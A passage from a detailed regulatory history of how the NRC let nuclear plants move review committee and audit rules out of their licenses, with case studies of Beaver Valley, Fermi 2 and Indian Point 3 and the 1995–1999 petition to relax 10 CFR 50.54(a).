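The staff's other reason was that a two-year interval was good enough because the standard permitted it. This has some force, since it would be odd for the NRC to insist that a plant was unsafe when it followed a standard the agency had endorsed. A regulator also needs a common minimum, or every plant's license would preserve whatever its first reviewers happened to write. On this view, Beaver Valley lost a margin that the regulations had never required.

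The six- and 12-month audit intervals also appeared in other plants' specifications and in the NRC's own guidance. When the agency endorsed N18.7 in the 1978 revision of Regulatory Guide 1.33, it added that plants should audit corrective action at least every six months, and compliance and staff performance at least every 12. Duquesne Light was committed to both the guide and the standard. A licensee could take an exception to part of a guide, but the staff did not mention one in their evaluation. They cited the standard's limit rather than the guide's stricter one, and did not explain why the shorter intervals were no longer worthwhile.

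The evaluation also contains no evidence from the plant. The staff did not discuss what the six-month audits had found, whether the findings justified the effort, or how well Duquesne Light had been correcting its problems. If years of audits had turned up little, that record could have supported a longer interval. Without it, the approval establishes only that the new intervals met a general minimum, not that the old ones were unnecessary at Beaver Valley.

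### The public notice

Nobody commented on the proposed finding that the amendments involved no significant hazards. The staff notified a Pennsylvania state official, who also had no comments. The lack of comments is poor evidence that the public accepted longer audit intervals, because a reader of the December notice would have had trouble finding them there.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission described the main change as "elimination of the references to specific frequencies" for the audits. Its notice omitted the old intervals, the new two-year maximum and the 25 percent grace period. To find them, a reader had to consult the application in a public document room in Washington or at a library in Aliquippa, near the plant. The Beaver Valley entry was one of many in a biweekly list. Comments were due within 30 days, but the deadline for requesting a hearing was January 13, 1995, 23 days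 after publication, with Christmas and New Year in between.

The notice included Duquesne Light's argument that the changes raised no significant hazard because audits do not start accidents and changing their frequency does not alter any equipment. Both statements are true, but the same reasoning would also have supported a proposal to abolish the audits. The finding of no significant hazard, however, governed only the timing of a hearing, and the NRC staff still had to decide separately whether to approve the amendments.

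### Relocation combined with relaxation

In a single application, Duquesne Light asked to move rules out of Beaver Valley's license and to loosen those for three audits, and the NRC approved both changes. Relocation could therefore change the rules themselves as well as the procedure for amending them later.

Combining the two changes was in one respect better for the public. If Duquesne Light had first moved the audit intervals unchanged and lengthened them later under 50.54(a), the public would have had notice only of the move. The combined request put the longer intervals through the more open procedure too, although the notice revealed little.

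In April 1994, Duquesne Light had asked the NRC to approve a longer maximum interval between reviews, apparently of safety-related procedures (Sieber, 1994, *Quality Assurance Program Description Change*). The request cited the part of 50.54(a) that covers changes needing approval. At least in this instance, the company treated a longer interval as a change that needed the NRC's prior approval, which is how the 1983 rule was supposed to work.

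But 50.54(a) could protect only the company's commitments. After August 1995, Duquesne Light was committed to auditing according to safety significance and at least every two years. It could have audited corrective action every six months in 1996 and every 20 months in 1998 without necessarily reducing any commitment, because both intervals were within the limit. The staff's claim that 50.54(a) provided "sufficient control" was reasonable for the two-year limit, but the rule could not preserve the six-month interval, which had been removed before that control began to apply.

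### The committee rules that stayed

The amendments moved the audit schedule out of the license, but the license still listed most of the subjects the plant had to audit and still put the offsite committee in charge of the audits. Finished reports had to reach the senior vice president and the managers of the audited areas within 30 days.

The new pages issued by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also kept the rules for the committees. The onsite committee needed at least one member from each of nine fields, from operations to chemistry. If it disagreed with the general manager in charge of the plant, it had to notify the senior vice president and the offsite committee in writing within 24 hours. The general manager's decision still stood. The offsite committee needed at least five members. At Unit 2, it kept the usual rules on twice-yearly meetings, a quorum of five and a limit on members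 who ran the plant. Unit 2 also kept its independent safety group of at least five full-time engineers.

These rules had already changed while they were in the license. Unit 2's original specifications named 11 positions on the offsite committee, including a site manager from Westinghouse, the reactor's manufacturer, and an outside chemistry consultant. By August 1995 the license required only five or more people with enough combined experience, and no longer guaranteed a seat to anyone from outside the company. Every engineer in the independent safety group had originally needed a degree, but by then half could qualify by experience alone. The 1995 amendments changed only a job title in the offsite committee's membership rule and left the engineers' qualifications as they were, so Duquesne Light must have obtained these changes through earlier amendments.

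Those earlier changes weaken the arguments both for keeping the rules in the license and for moving them. Keeping them in the license did not prevent a company from loosening them, though it did bring NRC review and public notice. Out-of-date job titles were a weak reason to move the rules, because the NRC had already removed a list of titles from a membership rule and left the rule in the license.

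In their evaluation, the staff went well beyond Duquesne Light's request, writing that administrative controls on "the review and audit functions", including their frequencies, "should be relocated" to the quality assurance program. Their arguments about duplication, the Trojan standard and 50.54(a) would have applied equally to a quorum or a meeting schedule. The committee rules at Beaver Valley seem to have stayed in the license mainly because the company had not asked to move them.

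## The 1995 guidance letter and the model evaluation for Fermi 2

In December 1995 the NRC staff gave all licensees general guidance on relocating committee rules and other administrative controls. A month later, the staff began applying it to Fermi 2, a reactor in Newport, Michigan. Its owner, Detroit Edison, wanted to remove most of the administrative controls from its license, including the rules for both review committees and its independent safety engineering group.

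### The model specifications, 1992 to 1995

The improved standard technical specifications of September 1992 kept a section on reviews and audits, so the subject stayed in the license, but the section no longer prescribed two committees with fixed members. Instead, the licensee had to describe how it would carry out independent reviews and audits, and it could use a standing committee, a department or qualified individuals.

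The NRC reconsidered the whole chapter a year later. On October 25, 1993, William Russell, a senior official in its reactor office, sent the owners groups a broad review of the administrative controls. *Summary of Owners Groups Meeting on the Improved Standard Technical Specifications* (Grimes, 1994) reports that the groups discussed the review that December with Christopher Grimes, head of the NRC's technical specifications branch, and agreed to reply with a marked-up version of the chapter. The branch also asked them to explain where each relocated rule would go and what would control later changes to it. The groups were willing to discuss 10 CFR 50.54 and 50.59 as controls, but not the locations, which could vary from plant to plant. The location mattered for the committee rules because 50.54(a) would require NRC approval to reduce a committee's quorum and 50.59 almost never would.

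The branch's guide for reviewing conversions to the new specifications sorted changes into relocations, more restrictive changes, less restrictive changes and editorial changes. For each relocated requirement, the staff had to name in its evaluation the document the requirement moved to and the regulation that would control later changes. A reviewer who followed this guide at Beaver Valley would have listed the longer audit intervals separately from the relocation, making them easier to find.

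The first revision of the model specifications, in April 1995, dropped the section on reviews and audits. A licensee that converted to the revised text would no longer have committee rules in its license. The staff wrote the December letter for plants whose older specifications still contained these rules.

### The terms of Administrative Letter 95-06

The NRC sent its letter, *Relocation of Technical Specification Administrative Controls Related to Quality Assurance* (1995), to every holder of an operating license or construction permit for a power reactor. The staff expected relocation to save work because licensees would write fewer amendment requests and the NRC would review fewer. They considered the quality assurance program a "logical candidate" for the rules because the NRC had already accepted each licensee's program and 50.54(a) controlled changes to it.

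The rules on the independent safety engineering group could move to the quality assurance program if the program contained a commitment on the group's functions, in detail "comparable to that previously contained in the technical specifications". This wording leaves some doubt about whether the commitment also had to cover the group's size and qualifications. At Fermi 2, the license text in Stefano (1987), *Amendment No. 11 to Facility Operating License No. NPF-43*, required at least five full-time engineers on the site. Each needed a degree and two years' professional experience, one of them in the nuclear field. They studied operating experience from Fermi and similar plants, checked independently that people did their work correctly, and sent recommendations to the group vice president. A company could have described these functions in detail without promising five engineers. If it moved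 the text intact, which the staff said would simplify their review, it would also keep the five-engineer minimum.

A licensee could move the existing text on review committees intact, or it could describe the review and audit organizations and cite industry standards, such as ANSI N18.7, that "explicitly duplicate" the old rules. Because the duplication had to be explicit, a standard that called for regular meetings, for example, could not replace a rule that required monthly ones.

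Audit intervals were the one subject on which the letter let a licensee loosen a rule while moving it. The licensee could replace fixed intervals with a schedule based on how well each part of the plant was performing, provided that no interval exceeded the two years in N18.7. There were two exceptions:

- Where a regulation set the interval, as for the emergency and security plans, that interval still applied.
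- The fire protection audit by outside consultants had to take place every three years, as before.

Yearly fire protection audits could move to a maximum of 24 months if reviews of performance justified it.

A licensee could move its rules on reviewing procedures into its quality assurance program if it committed to an accepted standard such as N18.7. It was also supposed to move any plant-specific rules that the standard did not duplicate. The same applied to rules on records, except that citing an accepted standard was enough where that standard explicitly contained the old requirement.

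In each case the staff relied on 50.54(a) to control later changes. At the end of the letter, however, they said that an industry petition had led them to reconsider which program changes should need NRC approval. Licensees could therefore move their rules into a program whose change controls the NRC might soon relax.

### How voluntary the letter was

The staff wrote that any request based on the letter was voluntary and that the letter did not "transmit or imply" new requirements or staff positions. A licensee could keep its old specifications, but one that wanted to move its rules, such as Detroit Edison, had to meet the conditions.

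Detroit Edison had applied on December 15, 1994, almost a year before the guidance letter. Six weeks after the letter, Colburn (1996), the NRC's project manager for Fermi 2, replied in *Proposed Changes to Administrative Controls Section of the Fermi 2 Technical Specifications*, telling the company to revise its request to match the new guidance. The staff had mostly used the general letter to describe ways to make their review easier, but Colburn wrote that Detroit Edison "must" move the committee rules intact or capture them in a description with suitable standards, and "must" commit to the two-year limit on audits.

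The claim that the letter contained no new positions is harder to accept. In March 1996, Dorman told project managers not to use safety evaluations that predated the letter as precedents, because they might not reflect "current staff positions". That excluded the Beaver Valley evaluation, which was seven months old. If the letter had only restated settled positions, most of the earlier evaluations should have remained usable. Reviewers had probably followed different practices, one of which became the guidance in the letter.

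At the December 1993 meeting, the owners groups asked for a quicker way to get improvements approved than the generic letter, the NRC's formal notice to a whole class of licensees. Christopher Grimes told them that a generic letter was the only way to develop new generic positions until the NRC set up another process. He planned to write one on the administrative controls. The staff could issue the 1995 guidance as an administrative letter, without the generic letter process, because they called it a summary of existing positions. Skipping that process probably did the committees little harm, because the conditions on their rules were fairly strict. The two-year audit limit deserved more discussion, since it allowed much longer gaps than many licenses did.

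Colburn also refused some of Detroit Edison's requests. The license had to keep the minimum qualifications for plant staff, a requirement for limits on working hours, and the rules on entry to high-radiation areas. He explained only the last refusal, saying that the company controlled those areas by alternative methods that needed prior approval under NRC regulations. The rule on qualifications was little more than a commitment to meet an industry standard, ANSI N18.1, so the NRC staff could have called it redundant once the quality assurance program contained the same commitment. They kept it in the license but allowed the qualifications for offsite committee members to be removed, and did not explain the difference.

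### Which document, and which test

Detroit Edison had proposed moving the rules on its safety engineering group to the safety analysis report, but Colburn told it to use the quality assurance program instead. At Fermi 2, that program is section 17.2 of the safety analysis report, as the plant's senior vice president, Gipson (1994), noted in *Quality Assurance Program Change and Revision to Commitment*. Changes to section 17.2 come under 50.54(a), while 50.59 governs most of the rest of the report. Colburn's correction therefore put the rules in a different chapter of the same report, but it meant the company would need NRC approval to cut the group from five engineers to three.

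He was less careful with the rule requiring the onsite committee to review events reportable to the NRC. He let Detroit Edison move it to the safety analysis report without specifying the quality assurance section, where the company later put it anyway.

The NRC's *Efficient Adoption of Improved Standard Technical Specifications* (1996), known as Administrative Letter 96-04, reported that some other licensees had put relocated requirements in plant procedures, where there was still less control, and had promised to apply 50.59 to later changes. Section 50.59 itself covered procedures described in the safety analysis report, so a rule found only in another procedure would have depended largely on that promise. The NRC staff asked licensees to put such requirements in the safety analysis report or in the bases, the explanations that accompany the technical specifications. A separate manual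 was acceptable if the safety analysis report referred to it.

### The redundancy argument

The model safety evaluation that Dorman circulated in March 1996 used Detroit Edison's request as its example. The staff acknowledged that reviews and audits helped confirm that a plant was working safely and gave senior managers assessments of its operation and recommendations for improving it. But they concluded that the license did not need the rules, because a plant's quality assurance program already implemented the NRC's regulations on review and audit, and 50.54(a) would control later changes.

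The argument depends on what the regulations required. The staff cited Criterion XVIII of Appendix B, N18.7 and several other rules for audits, Criteria II and V for written procedures, and Criterion XVII for records. They cited no criterion for the committees' reviews. None of the 18 criteria requires a standing review committee, much less a quorum or a limit on members who run the plant. The closest is Criterion I, which requires people who perform quality assurance functions to have enough authority and independence to find problems and get them solved, but an ordinary quality assurance department can meet it.

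The committees were therefore compulsory because the license required them and because the licensee had committed to N18.7 in its quality assurance program. Appendix B did not require them. Once a company removed the rules from its license, only its own commitments still required the committees, so calling the license rules "redundant" was accurate only to the extent that those commitments matched them.

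The staff explained this better in a later evaluation for Indian Point 3 in New York, which Wunder (1999) sent to the licensee with *Issuance of Amendment for Indian Point Nuclear Generating Unit No. 3*. They referred to review and audit functions "required by the licensee's quality assurance program", and wrote that the relocated rules would form the basis for the plant's continued compliance with Appendix B. On this view, the regulation sets a general duty, the committees are the company's accepted way of meeting part of it, and the company must do what it has promised. This is a reasonable way to regulate and keeps the rules binding, but it implies that Appendix B does not itself supply the details.

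This becomes a practical problem when a licensee asks to reduce a commitment, because the NRC then considers whether the program still satisfies Appendix B. Detroit Edison submitted such a reduction on December 22, 1994, and the NRC accepted it in a letter of March 9, 1995, because it found that the revised program still met Appendix B. A reviewer who applied only that test would have had little basis for refusing a smaller committee. Reviewers could also use N18.7 and the staff's own review plan, so the committees still had some protection, but the real minimum was now the industry standard. The NRC took 77 days to reply. If the 60-day clause was already in force, the reduction would have counted as accepted more than two weeks before the NRC wrote.

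An earlier Detroit Edison request shows how a company might argue for a cut. The company asked for approval to stop requiring the offsite committee to review every trend analysis report from the quality assurance department. It argued that the committee already had a long list of duties and would probably look at any significant report anyway. It added that this duty did not appear in Appendix B, Fermi 2's technical specifications or N18.7. The argument was plausible, and after relocation a company could make it about many more duties, because the technical specifications would no longer contain them.

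### The drafters' notes

The model evaluation was an unfinished sample, and its drafters had left notes to each other in brackets. In some of the notes, they questioned the reasoning in the surrounding text.

The most important comment concerns the rules for reviewing procedures. The sample text described at length how N18.7 covered the subject. A drafter objected that this made the standard seem adequate by itself, and wrote, "I'm not sure that a one for one correlation exists". The drafter thought Detroit Edison would probably have to add language to its program, at least on temporary changes to procedures. Under Fermi 2's license, two managers had to approve such a change, at least one of them with a senior operator license for the plant, and a full review had to take place within 14 days. The quality assurance program now has its own section on temporary changes, so the company did not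 rely on the standard alone.

The doubt also applies to the committees, although the note was not about them. In both cases the staff treated a commitment to N18.7 as a substitute for the license rules, as they had at Beaver Valley, where some of those rules were stricter. The sample evaluation does not compare the two texts for the committees, but the requirement to move the rules intact or cite an explicit duplicate would have dealt with the problem if reviewers enforced it.

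In the sample text, the company had supplied a revised program and the staff had "verified" that it adequately covered the safety engineering group. According to another note a few lines later, the program did not yet contain those provisions, and the amendment "cannot be accepted" until it did. The standard wording may be innocent, since a template describes a finished case, but it described a check that nobody could yet have made, and a busy reviewer might have left it in.

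A warning that the program lacked provisions for performance-based audits had also been copied by mistake into the sample's section on record retention, where it has no obvious relevance. Colburn's letter to the company included the warning under both procedures and records but omitted it from the item on reviews and audits, where it belonged. Still, the staff's main demand was clear: they would not remove the old rules based only on a general regulation, and the company had to put the new text in its program first.

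A draft license condition of June 18, 1997, made that demand binding. It authorized Detroit Edison to relocate the requirements and gave it 90 days to put them in the documents described in its application and in two supplements from 1996. If the company deleted the rules without adding them to the program, it would violate its license. The application was by then two and a half years old, partly because of guidance that did not exist when the company applied.

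### A partial move at Indian Point 3

The Power Authority of the State of New York, which owned Indian Point 3, made a more limited change on February 25, 1999. It moved the offsite committee's review subjects, audits and most of its reporting rules to a new appendix in the quality assurance chapter of the safety analysis report. Wunder's package describes the transfer as "verbatim", so the committee's work initially stayed the same.

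The license kept the quorum rule. The chairman and a majority of the members had to attend, no more than two alternates could vote, and people with direct responsibility for running the plant had to be in the minority. It also kept a 30-day deadline for sending minutes to the chief nuclear officer. The license now required only that the committee follow the quality assurance program on subjects and audits.

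This division was sensible in one respect, because lists of subjects may need frequent revision, while the limit on operating managers protects the committee's independence and has little reason to change. But an independent quorum is useful only if the committee examines the right subjects, and the license no longer specified them.

The staff wrote that the review and audit provisions satisfied the regulation's criteria for administrative controls, but in the next sentence that the same provisions did not meet the current criteria for inclusion in the technical specifications. They also wrote that the move would preserve "an equivalent level of regulatory authority", which was true of enforcement but not of control over later changes.

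Indian Point 3 also provides mixed evidence on how heavy the old burden was. In 1993 the Power Authority requested a license amendment partly to settle when committee minutes counted as approved, since members received drafts within 30 days but endorsed them only at their next meeting. There seems little reason for a federal license to cover that. But the NRC's *Issuance of Amendment for Indian Point Nuclear Generating Unit No. 3* (1995) records that the Power Authority applied in July 1995 to replace the list of job titles on its onsite committee with general membership rules, and had its answer in September. In two months, that amendment solved the problem licensees complained about most while keeping the membership rule in the license.

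### Fermi 2's committees before and after

Fermi 2 moved much more. The table compares the license as of October 1987, from Stefano, with the quality assurance program of November 2024, from the plant's updated safety analysis report, DTE Electric Company's *Fermi 2 UFSAR* (2024). DTE Electric was formerly called Detroit Edison.

| Rule | License, 1987 | Quality assurance program, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
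| Onsite committee: members | Nine named posts, with the plant manager as chairman | 6 to 11 managers from areas including operations, maintenance, radiation protection, engineering and quality assurance |
| Onsite committee: meetings | At least once a month | "Periodically" and as situations demand |
| Onsite committee: quorum | Chairman or a vice chairman and four members; no more than two voting alternates | Same |
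| Onsite committee: administrative procedures | Reviews all of them | Reviews those that could affect nuclear safety |
| Onsite committee: violations of the technical specifications | Investigates all of them | Not among its listed duties |
| Onsite committee: disagreement with the plant manager | Written notice to a vice president and the offsite committee within 24 hours; the manager decides | Same |
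| Offsite committee: members | At least nine, all with degrees | No minimum number; ten years of power plant experience, three of them nuclear, can replace a degree |
| Offsite committee: meetings | At least once every six months | At least twice a year |
| Offsite committee: quorum | Chairman or alternate and half the other members; operating managers in the minority | Same, with a minimum of four |
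| Offsite committee: minutes | Within 14 days | "Promptly" |
| Audits of compliance and of staff performance | Every 12 months | Every 24 months, or 30 with a grace period |
| Audit of corrective action | Every 6 months | Every 12 months, or 15 with a grace period |
| Independent safety engineering group | At least five full-time engineers | No such group in the organization described |

The texts are 37 years apart, and comparing them does not show which changes came with the move. Some may have come through license amendments before 1997. The 1987 amendment updated job titles and strengthened the onsite committee's responsibilities, after a wait of more than nine months. The 30-month limit on audits very probably came later, since the NRC was insisting on a two-year maximum in January 1996.

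The rules that most directly protect independence have lasted well at Fermi 2 since their relocation. Operating managers must still be in the minority when the offsite committee does its work. The onsite committee must still report a disagreement with the plant manager within a day. The offsite committee still reviews almost the same subjects, including violations, significant events and the evaluations that licensees write under 50.59.

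A few rules are better than before. The 2024 text no longer requires the plant manager to chair the committee that advises the plant manager, as was the case in 1987. Quality assurance is now represented on the onsite committee. The program also requires more audits or surveillance in weak or declining areas, which Beaver Valley's new rule had left to the company's judgment.

Most of the losses are specific numerical requirements. "Periodically" is much weaker than "once a month", and it also affects how 50.54(a) applies later, because a company that went from monthly to quarterly committee meetings could say that the committee still met periodically and that no commitment had been reduced. "Promptly" has the same effect on the deadline for minutes. The offsite committee's meeting rule changed more subtly. Two meetings in a calendar year can fall in January and February, with the next two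 at the end of the following year, which leaves a gap far longer than six months.

The safety engineering group is the largest apparent loss. Other units now do some of its work. For example, a performance improvement manager handles lessons from operating experience, and the quality assurance department evaluates emerging safety problems. These arrangements may work as well or better, since a separate group of five can easily become isolated from the rest of the plant. But the program no longer guarantees five engineers who do only this work, and the performance improvement manager reports to the site vice president, whose organization runs the plant.

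The two committees also lost the duty to review changes to their own rules. Under the 1987 rules, both had to review every proposed change to the technical specifications, including changes to their own membership, meetings and powers. They still review changes to the technical specifications, but their own rules are now in the quality assurance program. The onsite committee's 2024 list of duties includes reviewing proposed changes to the fire protection, security and emergency plans, but not to the quality assurance program. Neither committee's list expressly requires it to review a proposal to reduce its own membership, although the offsite committee's charter may give it further work and managers can ask either committee for advice.

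## The industry petition to loosen changes to quality assurance programs, 1995 to 2000

On June 8, 1995, the Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC to loosen 10 CFR 50.54(a), the rule that protected review committee rules after they moved into quality assurance programs. Under 50.54(a), a licensee needed NRC approval for any reduction in its quality assurance program commitments. The institute wanted the NRC to require approval only for changes that raised an unreviewed safety question or altered the technical specifications.

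At the time, Duquesne Light and Detroit Edison were both waiting for permission, the first to take audit intervals out of Beaver Valley's license and the second to remove Fermi 2's committee rules. Six months later the NRC told all licensees that they could move such rules into the quality assurance program. If the Commission had granted the petition, companies that moved their committee rules would then have changed them under a much easier test than the one for moving them.

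### The Regulatory Review Group, 1993

The institute could draw on criticism from inside the NRC. In January 1993 the agency's executive director had set up a Regulatory Review Group to find reactor regulations that could set goals instead of prescribing methods. Gillespie, Drouin and colleagues (1993), in *Regulatory Review Group Summary and Overview*, found little wrong with the technical content of the regulations. They found the deficiency in the rules for changing the programs that licensees write to carry out the regulations. Nobody had defined the word "commitment" or how a licensee could change one. Quality assurance and security plans also had no fixed minimum standard above which a licensee could make changes freely.

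Without a fixed standard, each licensee is held to whatever it last promised. A company that has promised four committee meetings a year needs approval to hold two, while another may have promised only two from the start. This gives companies a reason to promise little, which is a defect in the rule. But Appendix B, the obvious candidate for a fixed standard, does not require the committees. Their rules were protected because each licensee was held to its own promises, which is the feature the group criticized.

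The group drafted a revision of 10 CFR 50.54 as its main proposal for rulemaking. The utilities agreed with the proposal, as did the NRC's research office and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of technical experts that advises the Commission. Others on the NRC staff saw no need to amend the rule.

The group also found that some of the industry's regulatory burden was self-imposed. Several companies had recently looked for the causes of their regulatory costs, and most of the items they identified were commitments they could have changed without formal NRC action. Licensees were in the habit of asking for a review first. Although the group wanted more flexibility, Gillespie and colleagues also recommended that the NRC staff keep appropriate control over material moved from the technical specifications to licensee-controlled documents.

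### The institute's case

The petition, which Norry forwarded to the research office, said that NRC reviewers sometimes read 50.54(a) as requiring approval for any change to a quality assurance program, however minor. Companies and reviewers then argued at length over what "reduction in commitment" meant. The institute listed five subjects of dispute:

- who in the company had to approve procedures;
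- how the company described its organization;
- how often it carried out audits, reviews or surveillance;
- whether it could adopt a newer national standard;
- whether it could replace its original quality processes with more efficient ones.

The item on audits and reviews could easily have covered a review committee's meetings. The institute limited the item to frequencies with "minimal, if any" safety significance but did not explain how to identify them.

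A working group of industry representatives estimated that these disputes cost the industry more than $1 million a year, excluding the NRC's own costs and fees. With about 110 operating reactors, that was roughly $9,000 per reactor, a trivial sum for a nuclear plant. The institute gave more weight to another problem, saying that companies sometimes hesitated to improve their programs because a reviewer might see the new text as a reduction. This is plausible, since replacing a clumsy check with a better one does delete a commitment, but the petition names no plant where it had happened.

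The institute's argument from consistency was better. Under 10 CFR 50.59, a licensee could modify safety equipment without NRC approval if the change raised no unreviewed safety question, but it needed approval to drop a minor commitment in the quality assurance chapter of the same safety analysis report. The institute saw no reason to treat a change as more important merely because it affected quality assurance.

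The institute also had to address the reason for the 1983 rule, which was that some companies had let their programs deteriorate without telling the NRC. It replied that licensees would continue to report their changes and to seek approval for any that raised an unreviewed safety question. This would have prevented secrecy, but a company could still have weakened its program and reported the change a year later.

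On August 29, 1995, NRC staff met the institute's representatives and asked which program changes would still need approval, mentioning departures from endorsed standards and reorganizations that reduced the quality assurance department's authority. According to Haass (1995), in *Summary of the NEI Meeting on Their Petition*, the representatives had not yet defined these changes. They thought licensees would probably have to assess for themselves whether their programs were becoming less effective. Two days later, the staff relied on the existing 50.54(a) when approving the Beaver Valley amendments.

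### The question about relocated committees

The NRC published the petition for comment in September 1995 with eight questions. In the third, it asked whether licensees should now have to submit changes in their safety review committees to the NRC in advance only if the changes raised an unreviewed safety question, and what kind of change would raise one. It also asked whether the committee rules should move again, to a document whose changes the NRC would see in advance.

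The institute wanted the committee rules to stay in the quality assurance program, under the same 50.59 test as the rest of the program. Travers told the Commission that the institute had argued that having two procedures for changing one document would cause confusion and go against the Regulatory Review Group's advice. It added that licensees already used 50.59 for procedures and programs that did not involve equipment.

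This is a fair point about administration, but in Travers's summary of its reply, the institute did not identify any change to a committee that would raise an unreviewed safety question. The institute also said in its comments that the expense of pursuing such questions would discourage licensees from proposing changes that raised them. This would not have protected the committees if changes to their rules could never raise such a question.

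Nobody else answered the eight questions, so the only reply about the relocated committee rules came from the organization that wanted to make them easier to change. The NRC received 17 comment letters. Eleven came from licensees and the institute, and the NRC counted all eleven as supporting the petition. The other six came from individual citizens, two of whom worked in the nuclear field, and all six opposed it.

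The opponents gave several reasons:

- Licensees should not have such broad authority to change their programs without approval.
- They would use it to weaken quality assurance and design requirements for the dry casks that store spent fuel.
- Aging components called for more quality assurance.
- Nobody had provided specific guidance on what counted as an unreviewed safety question for such programs.
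- There was no effective system of performance indicators to reveal the effects of changes.
- The industry was not prepared to carry out the new system.
- Companies wanted to save money by eliminating safety jobs.

The complaint about guidance was the most influential because the NRC staff agreed with it. The point about performance indicators anticipated the staff's later plan to let licensees make more changes if they monitored the results. None of the reasons in the staff's summary concerned review committees. The opponents were mostly thinking about equipment and jobs, and the industry about cost.

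The industry was also less united than the count suggests. Detroit Edison agreed that the procedure was sometimes too burdensome for minor changes, but it did not want the 50.59 test. Goodman (1995), in *Comments on Petition for Rulemaking Regarding Changes to Quality Assurance Program*, explained that the company preferred to ask whether a change decreased the program's effectiveness, much as licensees already did for security plans. TU Electric, which ran the Comanche Peak plant in Texas, supported the institute's test. Terry (1995), in *Request for Public Comment on Nuclear Energy Institute 10 CFR 50.54(a) Petition*, called wording about decreased effectiveness vague and said it would give licensees little or no relief.

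Both companies' arguments had merit. A reviewer can at least ask whether a smaller committee does its job as well, which is more relevant than asking about accident probabilities. But the company and the reviewer could easily disagree about the answer. The NRC also rejected the effectiveness test because it expected the same disputes it was having over reductions in commitment.

### Why the NRC rejected the 50.59 test

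At first the staff planned to deny the petition. The NRC's *Letter to John C. Hoyle from William H. Rasin* (2001), an index to its file on the petition, lists work on a denial from May 1997 to May 1998. Joe Colvin of the institute wrote to the NRC's chairman on August 28, 1998, and by late September the staff were preparing a "partial acceptance". The index has only titles and dates, so it does not explain why the staff changed their plan.

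The staff still objected to the 50.59 test after that change. In his November 1998 paper, Travers told the Commission that one could determine how a change in hardware affected the availability of safety equipment, but could not do so with any certainty for a change in organizational responsibilities or training. The staff knew of no numerical relationship between the parts of a quality assurance program and the performance of equipment, and they doubted that anyone could write guidance to make up for the lack of one. The institute had offered draft guidance, but it relied heavily on an industry manual for evaluating hardware. The NRC was also troubled that the draft treated some changes to quality assurance programs as purely administrative and unrelated to safety.

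If licensees applied the test anyway, the staff expected them to make harmful changes on their own authority, such as making quality assurance inspectors less independent. An offsite committee could also become less independent if a company removed the limit on how many committee members run the plant.

The NRC staff admitted that neither they nor the industry had determined how much any quality assurance control added to a plant's margin of safety, though they considered the contribution positive on qualitative grounds. This lack of knowledge also weakened the staff's position, because an industry critic could fairly answer that the NRC was requiring plants to get approval before reducing commitments whose value it could not demonstrate.

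The dispute is therefore about commitments whose value is uncertain. The reduction-in-commitment test requires a company to persuade the NRC before cutting one, while the institute's test would have let the company cut it first. The difference hardly matters for job titles and organization charts, but the older test seems safer for review committees, because a weak committee may approve things for years before anyone notices what it has missed.

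The Commission nevertheless agreed with the institute that 50.54(a) was too stringent for minor changes. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards also wanted to relax it and preferred the staff's approach to the institute's. On January 20, 1999, the Commission approved a limited rule and told the staff to start work on a broader one. *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 1999) records a vote of 4 to 0, with a fifth commissioner absent but in favor. Although the Commission had turned down the institute's 50.59 test, it told the staff to consider whether licensees could use 50.59 for quality assurance after the NRC had finished revising it.

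### The six kinds of change freed in 1999

The NRC issued the change as a direct final rule, a faster procedure for uncontroversial changes. It published the text on February 23, 1999, and would have withdrawn it if anyone had sent a significant adverse comment within 30 days. The NRC received six comments, from three licensees, an industry group and two anonymous sources. One anonymous writer sent only the first page of a two-page letter, with no return address, so the agency could not ask about the rest. The NRC judged that none of the six comments was significantly adverse, and the rule took effect on April 26.

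From that date, six kinds of change no longer counted as reductions in commitment:

1. adopting a quality assurance standard that the NRC has approved and that is more recent than the licensee's current one;
2. using an alternative or exception that the NRC has approved in a safety evaluation, if the basis for the approval also applies to the licensee's plant;
3. replacing specific job titles with generic ones that make the function clear;
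4. replacing detailed organization charts with generic charts or text;
5. deleting text that duplicates a regulatory guide or standard to which the licensee is committed;
6. reorganizing, provided that the people and organizations performing quality assurance functions keep enough authority and independence from cost and schedule.

Licensees still had to satisfy Appendix B and report the changes afterwards. The NRC estimated that the rule would save an average of 40 hours of paperwork per submittal.

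The rule gave licensees much of what they wanted in the disputes the institute had listed over organization and newer standards, as long as the NRC had approved the standard. Licensees still normally needed the NRC's approval to change how often they carried out audits or reviews, so a company that wanted fewer committee meetings would have to ask.

The changes to titles and organization charts could affect a committee's membership list or its place in the organization, but they were mostly harmless. A new title was acceptable only if the position kept its function and its place in the organization, or if the change met the conditions for a reorganization. This addressed the clerical burden that licensees had complained about for years and left quorums and independence unchanged.

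The exception for other plants' alternatives could reach almost any committee rule. If the NRC let one plant replace its standing committee with a few full-time reviewers, another licensee could do the same without asking, as long as the reasons for the approval also applied to its plant. At a meeting in October 1998, this exception caused more discussion than the other five. The staff said that a licensee might copy anything from a single alternative to a complete program description, and they considered listing the available precedents on a website (Magruder, 1998, *Summary of Meeting Held on October 15, 1998, with NEI*).

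The licensee had to adopt any compensating measures that the NRC had relied on when it approved the original. Before 1997, NRC approval letters for program changes did not give reasons, so licensees could not use them as precedents unless the staff wrote the evaluations later. But the NRC did accept safety evaluations from the 1970s and 1980s, when it first licensed many of the plants, so a company could search about twenty years of approvals for a committee arrangement that suited it better.

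Under this change, a reviewer who accepted a smaller quorum at a well-run plant might also be accepting it for plants the reviewer had never considered. The Commission recognized this problem and told the staff to document the reasons for their approvals clearly. Good documentation would help an honest licensee judge whether a precedent applied, but the NRC saw that judgment only afterwards.

Newer standards, such as later editions of ANSI N18.7, could also change a committee's duties. The NRC explained in August 1999 that a licensee could adopt a newer standard without a regulatory guide endorsing it if the NRC had approved the standard in a safety evaluation for another plant and the same conditions applied. Another company's adoption of the standard without NRC approval was not sufficient.

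Deleting duplicate text, which looks like the most harmless of the six changes, can lead to the loss of a committee rule. The NRC expected the licensee to make sure that the guide or standard contained identical provisions. If it does, the deletion itself removes no requirement, but the committee rule then exists only in the standard. If the company later adopts a newer edition with a weaker rule, the old requirement disappears, and neither step needs approval. The NRC would have reviewed the newer edition at some point, though probably not with that company's committee in mind.

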